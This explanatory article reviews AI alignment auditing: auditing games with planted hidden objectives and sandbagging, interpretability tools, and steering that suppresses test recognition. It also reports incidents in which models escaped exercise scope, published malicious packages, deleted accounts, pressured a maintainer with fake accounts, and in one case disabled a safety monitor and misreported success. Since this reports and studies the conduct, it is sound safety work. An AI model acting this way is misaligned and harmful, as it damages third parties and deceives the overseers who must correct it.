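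Developers often train an assistant with the help of a reward model, which scores answers so that training can favour the high-scoring ones. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues deliberately trained an assistant to secretly exploit the reward model's errors. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), they first trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a bias towards chocolate in recipes, and others were dangerous, such as a bias against telling people to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

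Three of four human teams detected the hidden objective. Their tools included sparse autoencoders, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) credits their success to inspecting active features. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that success at this task in earlier work relied crucially on access to the model's training data. This result is therefore weak evidence that an outsider with only the model's activations would have found the fault.

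Four teams is also a small sample. Three successes out of four are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99% at 95% confidence, and all the teams were looking for the same fault. People can't replay the game once they know the answer. In 2025, Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* introduced an AI agent that could play it from scratch any number of times. A single agent won 13% of the time and tended to stick to its early ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agent, so both figures may overstate its ability.

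The agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on data that included the documents about the Oxford study, but failed with one trained without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the first autoencoder worked mainly as a complicated way of searching the training data.

### Fourteen faults and thirteen sets of tools

AuditBench covers a much wider range of faults. Its 56 main models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, with 14 behaviours planted across them, including flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. One behaviour, deferring to users even when they are wrong, resembles the medical chatbot's sycophancy.

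Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, either with examples of evasive answers alone or with a tougher method that also penalised confessions. Before this second stage, models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts and models trained on conversations on about 9%. The tougher method cut those rates to about 2% and 1%.

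An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could chat with the model in every run, and it made ten guesses at the end. A run counted as a success if any of the ten guesses was right.

| Tool added to chat | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent only chats with the model | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper | Has the model continue plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
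| User sampling, with a helper | Has the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | Supplies the opening words of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Petri transcripts | Supplies conversations from an automated behavioural tester | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Pushes activations towards honest answers | 22.3% |

The helper is another AI model that writes many varied prompts for the technique. Without it, the top three techniques did no better than chat alone. None of them reads the model's activations.

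White-box tools helped only with the easiest targets. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and then given the gentler training against confession. They made almost no difference on the equivalent models trained on conversations, and they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the tougher training. The features exposed the regulation bias, but prefilling with a helper found it more easily, in 15 of 16 attempts.

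Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agents often failed to use good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the known tests. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agents asked only generic questions about puzzles and coding. Noisy tools also led agents away from questions that would have worked. A more capable investigator might make better use of the same evidence, so these scores depend on the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, as well as the tools.

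### When some of the models are innocent

Every AuditBench model has a planted fault, so an agent that suspects all of them is never wrong, but a real auditor also has to clear sound models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested a lightweight version of Anthropic's pre-release audit on three saboteurs and two benign models, all based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The saboteurs had learned to damage Anthropic's own work but not to hide it. For example, when asked to fix a crashing safety monitor, one of them disabled the monitor's checks for misbehaviour and reported that the problem was solved.

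This audit was behavioural. An automated tester generated about 2,100 conversations, and a researcher who does the same job in real audits had two hours to examine the results. He classified all five models correctly. The automated tester alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged incriminating conversations with the other two, but those conversations did not stand out in averages over thousands of transcripts, many of which showed milder misbehaviour.

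Auditors did much worse against models designed to fool them. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, studied sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test. One team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. It gave some models harmless odd habits to confuse the auditors. After 160 person-hours with transcripts, prompts and probes, the auditing team had classified only one model correctly. It flagged all three benign models as sandbaggers and missed one of the two real sandbaggers.

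The probes had correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger, but they also responded to the harmless habits. In a second phase, the auditors could train the models, and they judged two of five correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbaggers' full performance, but it sometimes improved benign models too, so it worked better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it.

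### Turning an activation into text

One difficulty in these games was knowing what to look for. A probe tests for a property chosen in advance, and a sparse autoencoder produces a long list of features that someone still has to interpret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic built the natural language autoencoder to produce readable descriptions without anyone first choosing what to look for. It consists of two language models, a verbaliser and a reconstructor, which both start as copies of the model under study.

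1. Researchers take an activation $h$ from one chosen layer of the model.
2. They insert $h$ into a fixed prompt, in place of one token, and the verbaliser writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor reads only $z$ and produces a vector $\hat h$, its estimate of the original activation.
4. Training adjusts both models to reduce the squared error $\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2$. The reconstructor learns directly from the error, while the verbaliser learns by trial and error, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions.

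The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always guessing that average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The finished autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8, so their reconstructions from the text missed 20% to 40% of the variation in the activations.

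This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalised the verbaliser during the main training for drifting too far from its starting point. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled even as reconstruction improved. To check for a hidden code in the finished system, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which suggests most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

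### What the descriptions revealed about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of that model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it replied in Russian to a distressed user who had mentioned vodka. The descriptions referred to Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They found the same pattern in four more transcripts, each with a different language.

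This led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated the prompts in some of the training data into English but left the responses in the original language. They searched the data and found examples of this. These examples strongly support the diagnosis because they don't depend on the autoencoder being right.

In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool. An attribution graph, which estimates how features contribute to an output, supported this. It showed that features for a number ending in 91 were already active while the model read the question. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model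 had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive anyone.

A toy experiment tested whether a description could identify something the model was using. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers would bring a penalty, converted the original and edited versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. This produced odd answers more often than steering with a random vector did. However, the behaviour changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

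The researchers also tried the autoencoder on the Haiku 3.5 model with the hidden objective. They had trained the autoencoder without the fictional study or any other data specific to that model. Auditing agents with the autoencoder could identify the root cause without seeing the training data, which the researchers had not reliably achieved with earlier tools. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. Typically, an agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read the autoencoder's descriptions and found a reference to known biases of reward models.

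This is the best evidence so far that reading activations can uncover a fault whose source the auditor has never seen. But when the autoencoder was trained on a later layer, its output revealed individual biases and never mentioned reward models. The agents also didn't find significantly more of the model's odd behaviours. Before scoring the runs, the researchers changed an earlier grading rule to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals. That change seems reasonable, but it and the use of a different agent make comparison with the earlier 13% and 42% unreliable.

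### Invented detail

The descriptions often contain false statements. When the researchers gave the model a passage about Korean historical records, the autoencoder named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call such errors confabulations. They found that statements about a text's general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred across neighbouring tokens.

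The reconstructor offers a partial check, because deleting a true claim from a description usually harms reconstruction more than deleting a false one. However, the difference is too noisy to settle individual cases. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat with more training.

These checks all concern claims about the text the model was reading, which anyone can verify. The most important claims in an audit are about other things, such as whether the model suspects a test, and nobody knows whether the error rate is the same for those. The verbaliser is a full language model, so it may infer plausible details that are not in the activation. On the earlier ladder of claims, a description is at best evidence of presence. The Russian and calculator cases are convincing because the researchers also looked for other evidence.

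Auditors also have to choose which parts of a long transcript to examine. Each activation produces about 500 tokens of text, so covering every token becomes impractical when the transcript is longer than about ten thousand tokens.

### Steering a model away from recognising a test

A model that recognises an audit may behave better than it would in use, and may never write down its suspicion. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, which gives it material for blackmail. Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer and, in one transcript, never mentioned that the situation might be a test. The autoencoder's text for that transcript included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

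To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated descriptions of the activations at 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description mentioned an evaluation. They flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing. The measure can also miss recognition. On the blackmail test, it detected recognition less often than the model expressed it in writing, because the sampled tokens rarely fell near the relevant passage.

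Auditors can try to suppress this recognition with steering. For the Opus 4.6 audit, Anthropic computed a vector $v_\ell$ at each layer by subtracting the activations for an ordinary prompt from those for a matching prompt that described a test. Auditors then added a negative multiple of it while the model worked:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha v_\ell, \qquad \alpha < 0$$

The audit used steering strengths down to −0.1, about a tenth of the typical size of a middle-layer activation, because steering at that strength generally left the model coherent. It covered nine alignment evaluations. In six, the model showed almost no sign of recognizing that it was being tested, even without steering. In the other three, both the autoencoder's measure of recognition and the model's written mentions of testing fell steadily as the steering grew stronger.

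The fall in written mentions is the more persuasive result. Adding or subtracting a vector for "this is a test" in the activations may change what the verbaliser writes even if the model's behaviour doesn't depend on that information. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic avoids this problem. When the researchers did this for eleven evaluations, the autoencoder's measure stayed the same or fell in every case, though several of the changes were within the noise.

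Auditors also have to compare how often the model misbehaves with and without steering, because a model that is less likely to recognise a test doesn't necessarily behave worse. If it misbehaves more with steering, the unsteered test may have underestimated the problem. But the vector contains every difference between the two prompts used to make it, so subtracting it may also weaken the model's caution or attention to instructions. In AuditBench, for example, models steered towards honesty with another vector often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. Auditors can partly guard against such effects by repeating the test with random vectors of the same size and with vectors for unrelated concepts.

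### What a planted fault can show

Researchers can plant faults in a model to score auditing tools against a known answer, but the training that plants them can leave unusually obvious traces. Minder and colleagues gave an AI agent the differences between models before and after fine-tuning. It identified the broad subject of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models, and specific details over 30 times better. The traces appeared even when the models processed unrelated web text, probably because every training example shared a theme and the model learned to activate that theme on any text.

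Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the way a fault is planted affects how easily it can be found. They used seven training methods to give small models three harmless faults, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that each fault appeared about equally often under every method. An activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, identified the fault 41.1% of the time on average. When they put the faulty examples into the model's original training instead of adding them afterwards, the average fell to 10.8%.

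They also trained fresh models on the output of the faulty ones. These copies showed the fault about as often as the originals, but the oracle identified it only 16.3% of the time. Most tools did their best only when given a version of the model without the fault for comparison, and many real models have no natural equivalent.

Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated data into the training removed most of the traces. Szablewski and colleagues could not confirm that this works in general. In eight comparisons with the oracle, mixing made the fault harder to find in two, made it easier to find in two, and made little difference in four.

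Planting a fault can also make an audit unrealistically hard. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, examined models trained to follow a hidden rule when deciding whether to buy a car. The original training rewarded answering only "yes" or "no", and one of the models gave no reason for its decisions even when asked. In another set of 19 models, those that had kept more of their general knowledge were easier to read with the logit lens, a method that translates intermediate activations into likely next words (correlation 0.76). To limit the damage, Wang and colleagues suggest blending the altered weights with the original ones, which weakens the planted behaviour but keeps the model closer to normal.

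Auditing games remain useful for comparing tools on the same target and for showing that a tool can work. It is much harder to predict from their success rates how well a tool will find faults that arose by accident. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of tool that had helped in auditing games and found that none gave any benefit on naturally occurring behaviour.

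### When a search finds nothing

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a probability $p$ that a model has a certain fault. The search would detect the fault with probability $d$, and would raise a false alarm on a sound model with probability $f$. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the fault is there anyway is

$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

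Results from the AuditBench agent give two values for $d$. Using chat alone, the agent found excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but deference to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. If each fault has a 20% prior probability and there are no false alarms, a clean result lowers that probability to about 1.5% for the animal-welfare fault, but only to about 16% for deference. A clean result from the same agent and procedure is therefore much stronger evidence against the first fault than against the second.

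False alarms weaken the reassurance further. In the first phase of the sandbagging game, the auditors flagged every model except one, which was a sandbagger. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models, including those from a practice round, and one auditing team are too few to estimate a detection rate. Small samples also limit what good results can show. Finding three out of three saboteurs, none of which was hiding, is compatible at 95% confidence with a true detection rate as low as 37%.

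Larger games would reduce the statistical uncertainty, but only for the kinds of fault that researchers choose to plant. A useful game for the medical chatbot would include several versions of sycophancy, planted by different methods, along with models with no planted fault. Even a high detection rate in that game would be little evidence that the same search could find a fault nobody had thought to include.

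## Tracing the cause of a failure that has occurred

After a failure, investigators know which behavior they need to explain, and they have a transcript of what the model read, wrote and did. The transcript often seems to contain the explanation already, because the model wrote out its reasoning as it worked. Anthropic relied on that reasoning in July 2026, when it first described how its models had broken into real companies' systems, and it revised the account in September.

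### What each step can settle

Investigators usually start with the steps that take the least effort. Anyone who can send prompts to a model can try to reproduce a failure and vary the input, but searching the training data requires the developer's records.

| Step | What investigators do | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce | Run the same prompt many times | How often the failure happens | Why it happens |
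| Vary the input | Change one thing in the prompt and run it again | Whether that part of the input drives the failure | How the model gets from the input to the failure |
| Resample | Restart the model from a chosen point in the transcript, often after an edit | When the failure became likely and what would have stopped it | Whether a fresh run would reach that point |
| Read activations | Apply a probe, sparse autoencoder or natural language autoencoder | Whether the activations held something the model didn't write down | Whether the model used it |
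| Intervene | Ablate, patch or steer | Whether an internal state causes the behaviour | Where that state came from |
| Search the training | Look for similar episodes in training, then retrain with a change | Which training produces or prevents the fault | Where else the fault will appear |

Some failures happen in a single reply and take seconds to rerun. Others come after 30 hours and nearly 2,000 actions, and a fresh run from the first prompt would probably take a different course. With resampling, investigators instead cut the transcript at a point of interest, edit it if they have a hypothesis to test, and let the model continue from there many times.

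### Changing one thing in the prompt

Karvonen and colleagues automated the early steps with a pipeline called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). In one case, a user's animation script contained a function, `randomNum(max, min)`, that multiplied a random number between 0 and 1 by `max`, rounded down and added `min`. Calling `randomNum(10, 2)` therefore returns a whole number from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma-3-27B wrote that it returns 2 to 9.

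The investigator, itself an AI agent, renamed the parameters to `a` and `b` without changing the arithmetic. The mistake then appeared in 1 of 30 responses. The names `upper` and `lower` also triggered it, while `multiplier` and `offset` suppressed it. Gemma apparently relied on what the names suggested instead of working through the arithmetic.

CHIVE finds such cases by running a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and sampling 30 responses to each. The investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, picks out unexpected behaviour and runs 5 to 15 experiments on it, each with an edited prompt. A separate judge then scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation. Each investigation costs one or two dollars.

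Some of the causes would be hard to guess from the transcript. One model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the phrase was "I love being accepted" instead, the story stayed a comedy. In another case, a model helped an employee secretly get around a safety review, and the investigator traced this to an instruction for the model to be "direct, honest, and bold".

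Karvonen and colleagues don't treat the written explanations as ground truth, since many are probably incomplete or partly wrong. They rely on the measured effects instead. Each experiment becomes a claim that a particular edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The label depends on the observed change in the rate,

$$\Delta = \left|\,p_{\text{edited}} - p_{\text{original}}\,\right|$$

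A claim counts as true if $\Delta$ is at least 50 points and false if it is at most 15. For `randomNum`, $\Delta = |1/30 - 26/30|$, or 83 points, so the claim about renaming the parameters is true. The wide gap between the thresholds is sensible because the difference between two rates measured on 30 responses each has a standard error of up to 13 points. The false claims are hard to dismiss, since each was a hypothesis the investigator thought worth testing.

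AI judges also removed cases where an edit changed several things at once or where behaviour shifted for no apparent reason, such as a story's heroine changing from Sarah to Anna after a trivial rewording. Leaving these cases in did not change the overall findings.

### Why three tools didn't help

Karvonen and colleagues used these labelled claims to test interpretability tools on faults that nobody had planted. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read a transcript and a claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also make up to five calls to a tool that read the target model's activations. The tools were an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder.

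None of the tools improved predictions over using the transcript alone, for either Gemma-3-27B or the smaller Qwen3-8B. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. Claude Fable 5 spent a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool, but that didn't help either.

The predictor did use the tools' output, which sometimes corrected a prediction, for example by revealing an association that the model had memorised. But the output misled the predictor or left out the relevant fact often enough to cancel the gains. It nearly always mentioned both the thing the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but it didn't connect them. Among claims whose edit did change the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output described one as causing the other only 0.6% of the time. The task required evidence that the model used the information, but the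 tools only supplied evidence that it was present.

The test is too narrow to support a general claim that interpretability doesn't help. The tools could read activations but not change them, because a predictor that could patch or steer the model would come close to running the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict. This restriction excludes the methods with the strongest causal evidence. Each claim also concerns a single edit to a prompt, so the test provides little evidence about failures whose causes matter only in combination. Karvonen and colleagues also point out that anyone with access to the model could run the edited prompt instead of predicting its effect.

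If a suspected cause is in the prompt and the model is available, editing the prompt and rerunning the model is easier and more reliable than reading activations. Reading activations is more useful when the cause lies elsewhere. For example, no prompt edit could have revealed the half-translated training examples that led Claude Opus 4.6 to answer in Russian.

Karvonen and colleagues also used the experiments to train models to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour. After training, the models did substantially better on new investigations, including ones with prompts from a different source. They also improved on an older test in which researchers plant a hint in a question and ask whether removing it would change the answer. Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words gave weaker and mixed results. This matters because an explanation, unlike a yes-or-no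 prediction, can name a cause that the investigator hadn't thought of.

### Four break-ins and a revised account

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models entered real systems without permission. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it to them. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents. A later scan of 481 million transcripts found no incidents of similar severity beyond these four.

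The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5. The model reached the internet within about 30 actions and began trying to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. It had read a document suggesting that a user at the fictional target would install a package with that name. After more than a thousand actions, it managed to open an account and published the package. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a real security company's database.

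Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) relayed the reassuring July account that Mythos 5 had uploaded the package "believing it was part of a simulation". This account was based on the model's written reasoning, in which it regularly called the internet a simulation. In September Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on that reasoning. It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and to recklessness, meaning that they tended to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

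### Testing what Mythos 5 wrote against what it did

One possible explanation is that the model couldn't tell real systems from simulated ones. To test this, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the incident without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be probable signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated only 1% that way. It treated 72% as part of a simulation and didn't address the question for the other 27%.

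Some of that gap could be reasonable, because the prompt had told the model that it had no internet access, and the copies hadn't seen the prompt. A person given the same instructions might at first also have leaned towards thinking it was a simulation.

Resampling gave more direct evidence. Anthropic restarted the model just before it committed to the PyPI plan and altered the preceding output to make the internet look more real, for instance by adding genuine certificate details. The share of continuations in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. In one continuation, it wrote that it was looking at the real package index or "a very complete simulation", and proceeded anyway.

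This result is the strongest evidence against the July account. If a belief in the simulation had been driving the attack, weakening that belief should have made the attack less common. However, after a stronger edit, in which a line of output stated outright that the host was on the public internet and not a replica, the model never continued with the original upload. In 22% of continuations, it instead looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. So the model's conduct did depend on whether the target was real, but only when the evidence was unambiguous.

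Anthropic also inserted a reminder that only systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in the transcript, 55% when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, and 40% when three turns did. It never stopped without a reminder. Anthropic suspects that the model's recent actions gave it a kind of momentum, and found the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely.

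The model's answers to follow-up questions were less stable. Investigators paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. It said they might in about 88% of answers shortly after it committed to the PyPI plan, but almost never by the time it published the package. It admitted possible harm 27% of the time when promised that its answer would be a private note no operator would read, and 13% of the time without that promise. When it admitted some chance of harm and the investigators asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

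Anthropic writes that it trusts the written reasoning and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Yet written reasoning misled the company in July, and the answers changed with the wording of the question. In practice, the argument relies more on resampling, because it compares what the model did under different conditions and doesn't require the model to report its motives accurately. One weakness of resampling is that the edited transcripts still contain the model's earlier misconduct, which may make further misconduct more likely.

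### Similar break-ins with different causes

Claude Opus 4.7 also attacked a real company during an exercise. It had searched for its fictional target and found a business with nearly the same name. It downloaded user records and deleted an account. Unlike Mythos 5, it wrote plainly that the site and its users were real, but it assumed the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the site from the exercise network.

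Anthropic resampled this transcript with two kinds of clue:

| Clue added to the transcript | Continuations that still engaged with the company's system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing an established business | 67% |
| A banner stating that access is not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real made no difference, as expected for a model that already treated it as real, but evidence about permission had a large effect. With the banner in place, nearly all the remaining activity was reading pages or data. These experiments suggest that Opus 4.7 mainly failed to check whether it had permission. A developer who looked only at the outcomes of the two incidents might miss this and apply the same correction to both models.

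A third incident shows that one transcript can mislead. After its target machine shut down on schedule, an unreleased research model spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and broke into a neighbouring system. Eventually it recognised a real company's name and stopped. When Anthropic restarted the model from that point and let it take up to ten more actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of replays, so the original stop is weak evidence of a working safeguard.

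Suppose every stretch of ten actions gave the model an independent 5.5% chance of stopping. Its chance of having stopped after $k$ stretches would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.055)^k$$

which reaches about one half after 12 stretches, or 120 actions. If the decisions are closely correlated instead, a model that fails to stop once may carry on indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which of these is closer to the truth.

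When the researchers added instructions allowing the same model to end a broken task without penalty, it did so in every replay within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had tried to abort eight times, but a fault in the test software prevented it. Part of the cause in both cases was therefore that the exercise had become impossible and the model had no working way to end it.

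### What the activations added

Anthropic used two interpretability tools on these transcripts, the natural language autoencoder and the template lens (T-lens). The T-lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word in a large body of text. A high score for "perhaps" means the model is in a state it is often in just before that word appears, whether or not it then writes the word.

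When Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated, the T-lens showed raised scores for words of doubt at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in matched control text. The autoencoder's descriptions also hinted at doubt. For 44 of the 234 actions in which the model's reasoning referred to a simulation, a description indicated that the environment was real, although the surrounding text contained no such language. At one point the model wrote that it was on a simulated payment page, while the description referred to a real one.

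These numbers are suggestive at best. The T-lens difference is small. Anthropic does not report how often the autoencoder calls an environment real when the model is in an actual simulation, so the figure of 44 out of 234 is hard to interpret. The autoencoder's developers also found that it invents details.

Anthropic also looked for signs of rationalisation. In follow-up answers where Mythos 5 called its actions harmless, 4% had descriptions that repeatedly mentioned something like "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing an argument that it could continue, so the descriptions may only have summarised the text. For the research model, Anthropic could compare two groups of answers. The signal appeared in 10 of the 210 answers in which the model said it would not attack a real target and then carried on anyway, but never reliably in those where it acknowledged the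 target was real and stopped.

Anthropic concludes that the interpretability evidence only "weakly" suggests a mismatch between what Mythos 5 wrote and its internal state. Both tools read activations without changing them, and Anthropic reports no experiment in which it steered the model towards "this is real" and checked whether the attack stopped. The result would help determine how to fix the fault. If the model registers that a target is real and attacks anyway, clearer evidence in the prompt won't help much. If its context prevents it from registering this, clearer evidence or restarting with a fresh context might help.

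### Two investigations of one attack

Mythos 5 also caused an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, during a capture-the-flag exercise for which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) states that the attack caused no real-world harm.

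Anthropic and AISI shared findings during their separate investigations and published them on the same day in October. A small number of researchers on each side could read the unredacted transcripts. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's work. AISI had the full written reasoning of every model it tested and could run new experiments on the models, but it had no information about training. The paper's experiments rely on the models' behaviour, written reasoning and answers to questions, not on their activations. Anthropic, as the developer, also has the weights and the training records.

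AISI's main experiment used compaction. When a long task fills a model's input space, the software replaces the earlier transcript with a summary, and the model continues from that. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and removed misleading words such as "persona". They then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They either let the model continue from each version of the summary, with another AI simulating the internet, or asked it a question instead.

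After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued the task instead of answering, it kept attacking in all 25 runs, even with all 16 clarifications. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one unambiguous line stopped the PyPI upload. Placement may explain the difference. Anthropic's line appeared in the latest output, just before the model chose its next action and before it had published anything. AISI's clarifications were scattered through a summary of an attack already under way. The effect of Anthropic's scope reminder also faded, which suggests that a warning has less influence once the model has other things to act on.

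Other models showed the same gap. Six of the seven in AISI's main comparison, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, often continued the attack in conditions where they answered that it would harm a real person. The result depends partly on the question, since the gap was clear in only three models, all from Anthropic, when Järviniemi and colleagues asked just whether the maintainer was real.

### Is the reasoning motivated?

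Järviniemi and colleagues collected 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that the models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although many human programmers keep such a file. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as evidence of a simulation, although the year was correct. It gave more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability is a poor explanation. Every invalid argument supported the conclusion that would let it continue.

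AISI takes this as evidence of motivated reasoning, in which the model's conclusions depend on what would let it finish the task. Anthropic interprets its own incidents similarly, and also found that Mythos 5 became less likely to acknowledge that its targets were real as an attack progressed. The agreement is more convincing because the two sets of experiments used different transcripts and edits.

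Anthropic offers grounds for another explanation: many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may lean towards concluding that they are in one whenever they are unsure. In these incidents, that bias would produce the same mistakes as a bias towards "I may continue". A task in which the model could proceed only if its surroundings were real would help separate the two, because a model with motivated reasoning should then find bad arguments that they are real. Neither investigation describes such a test. The higher rate of admissions in "private" notes somewhat supports motivated reasoning, since a fixed assumption about simulations shouldn't depend on who will read the answer.

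Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise tests. Järviniemi and colleagues found that, in 100 simulated scenarios based on the incident, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1% and Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer Claude models raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs.

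Behavioural evidence alone can't easily resolve this. Auditors could steer the newer models away from recognising a test, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6, and see whether the attacks return. This is probably the best opportunity to use white-box methods in this case, and it requires access that AISI's experiments did not use.

### An investigation without the model

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI systems and investigates incidents, sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another but had set up a shared message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

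The investigators worked from roughly 1,300 transcripts with unedited reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. Their data did not include activations. OpenAI had deactivated the main model, an internal research model, after the incident, so the investigators couldn't query it or resample its transcripts. Their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

| Investigation | Written reasoning | New runs of the main model | Activations | Training records |
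|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AISI, October | Yes | Yes | Not used | No |
| METR, August | Yes | No | Not among the data | Out of scope |

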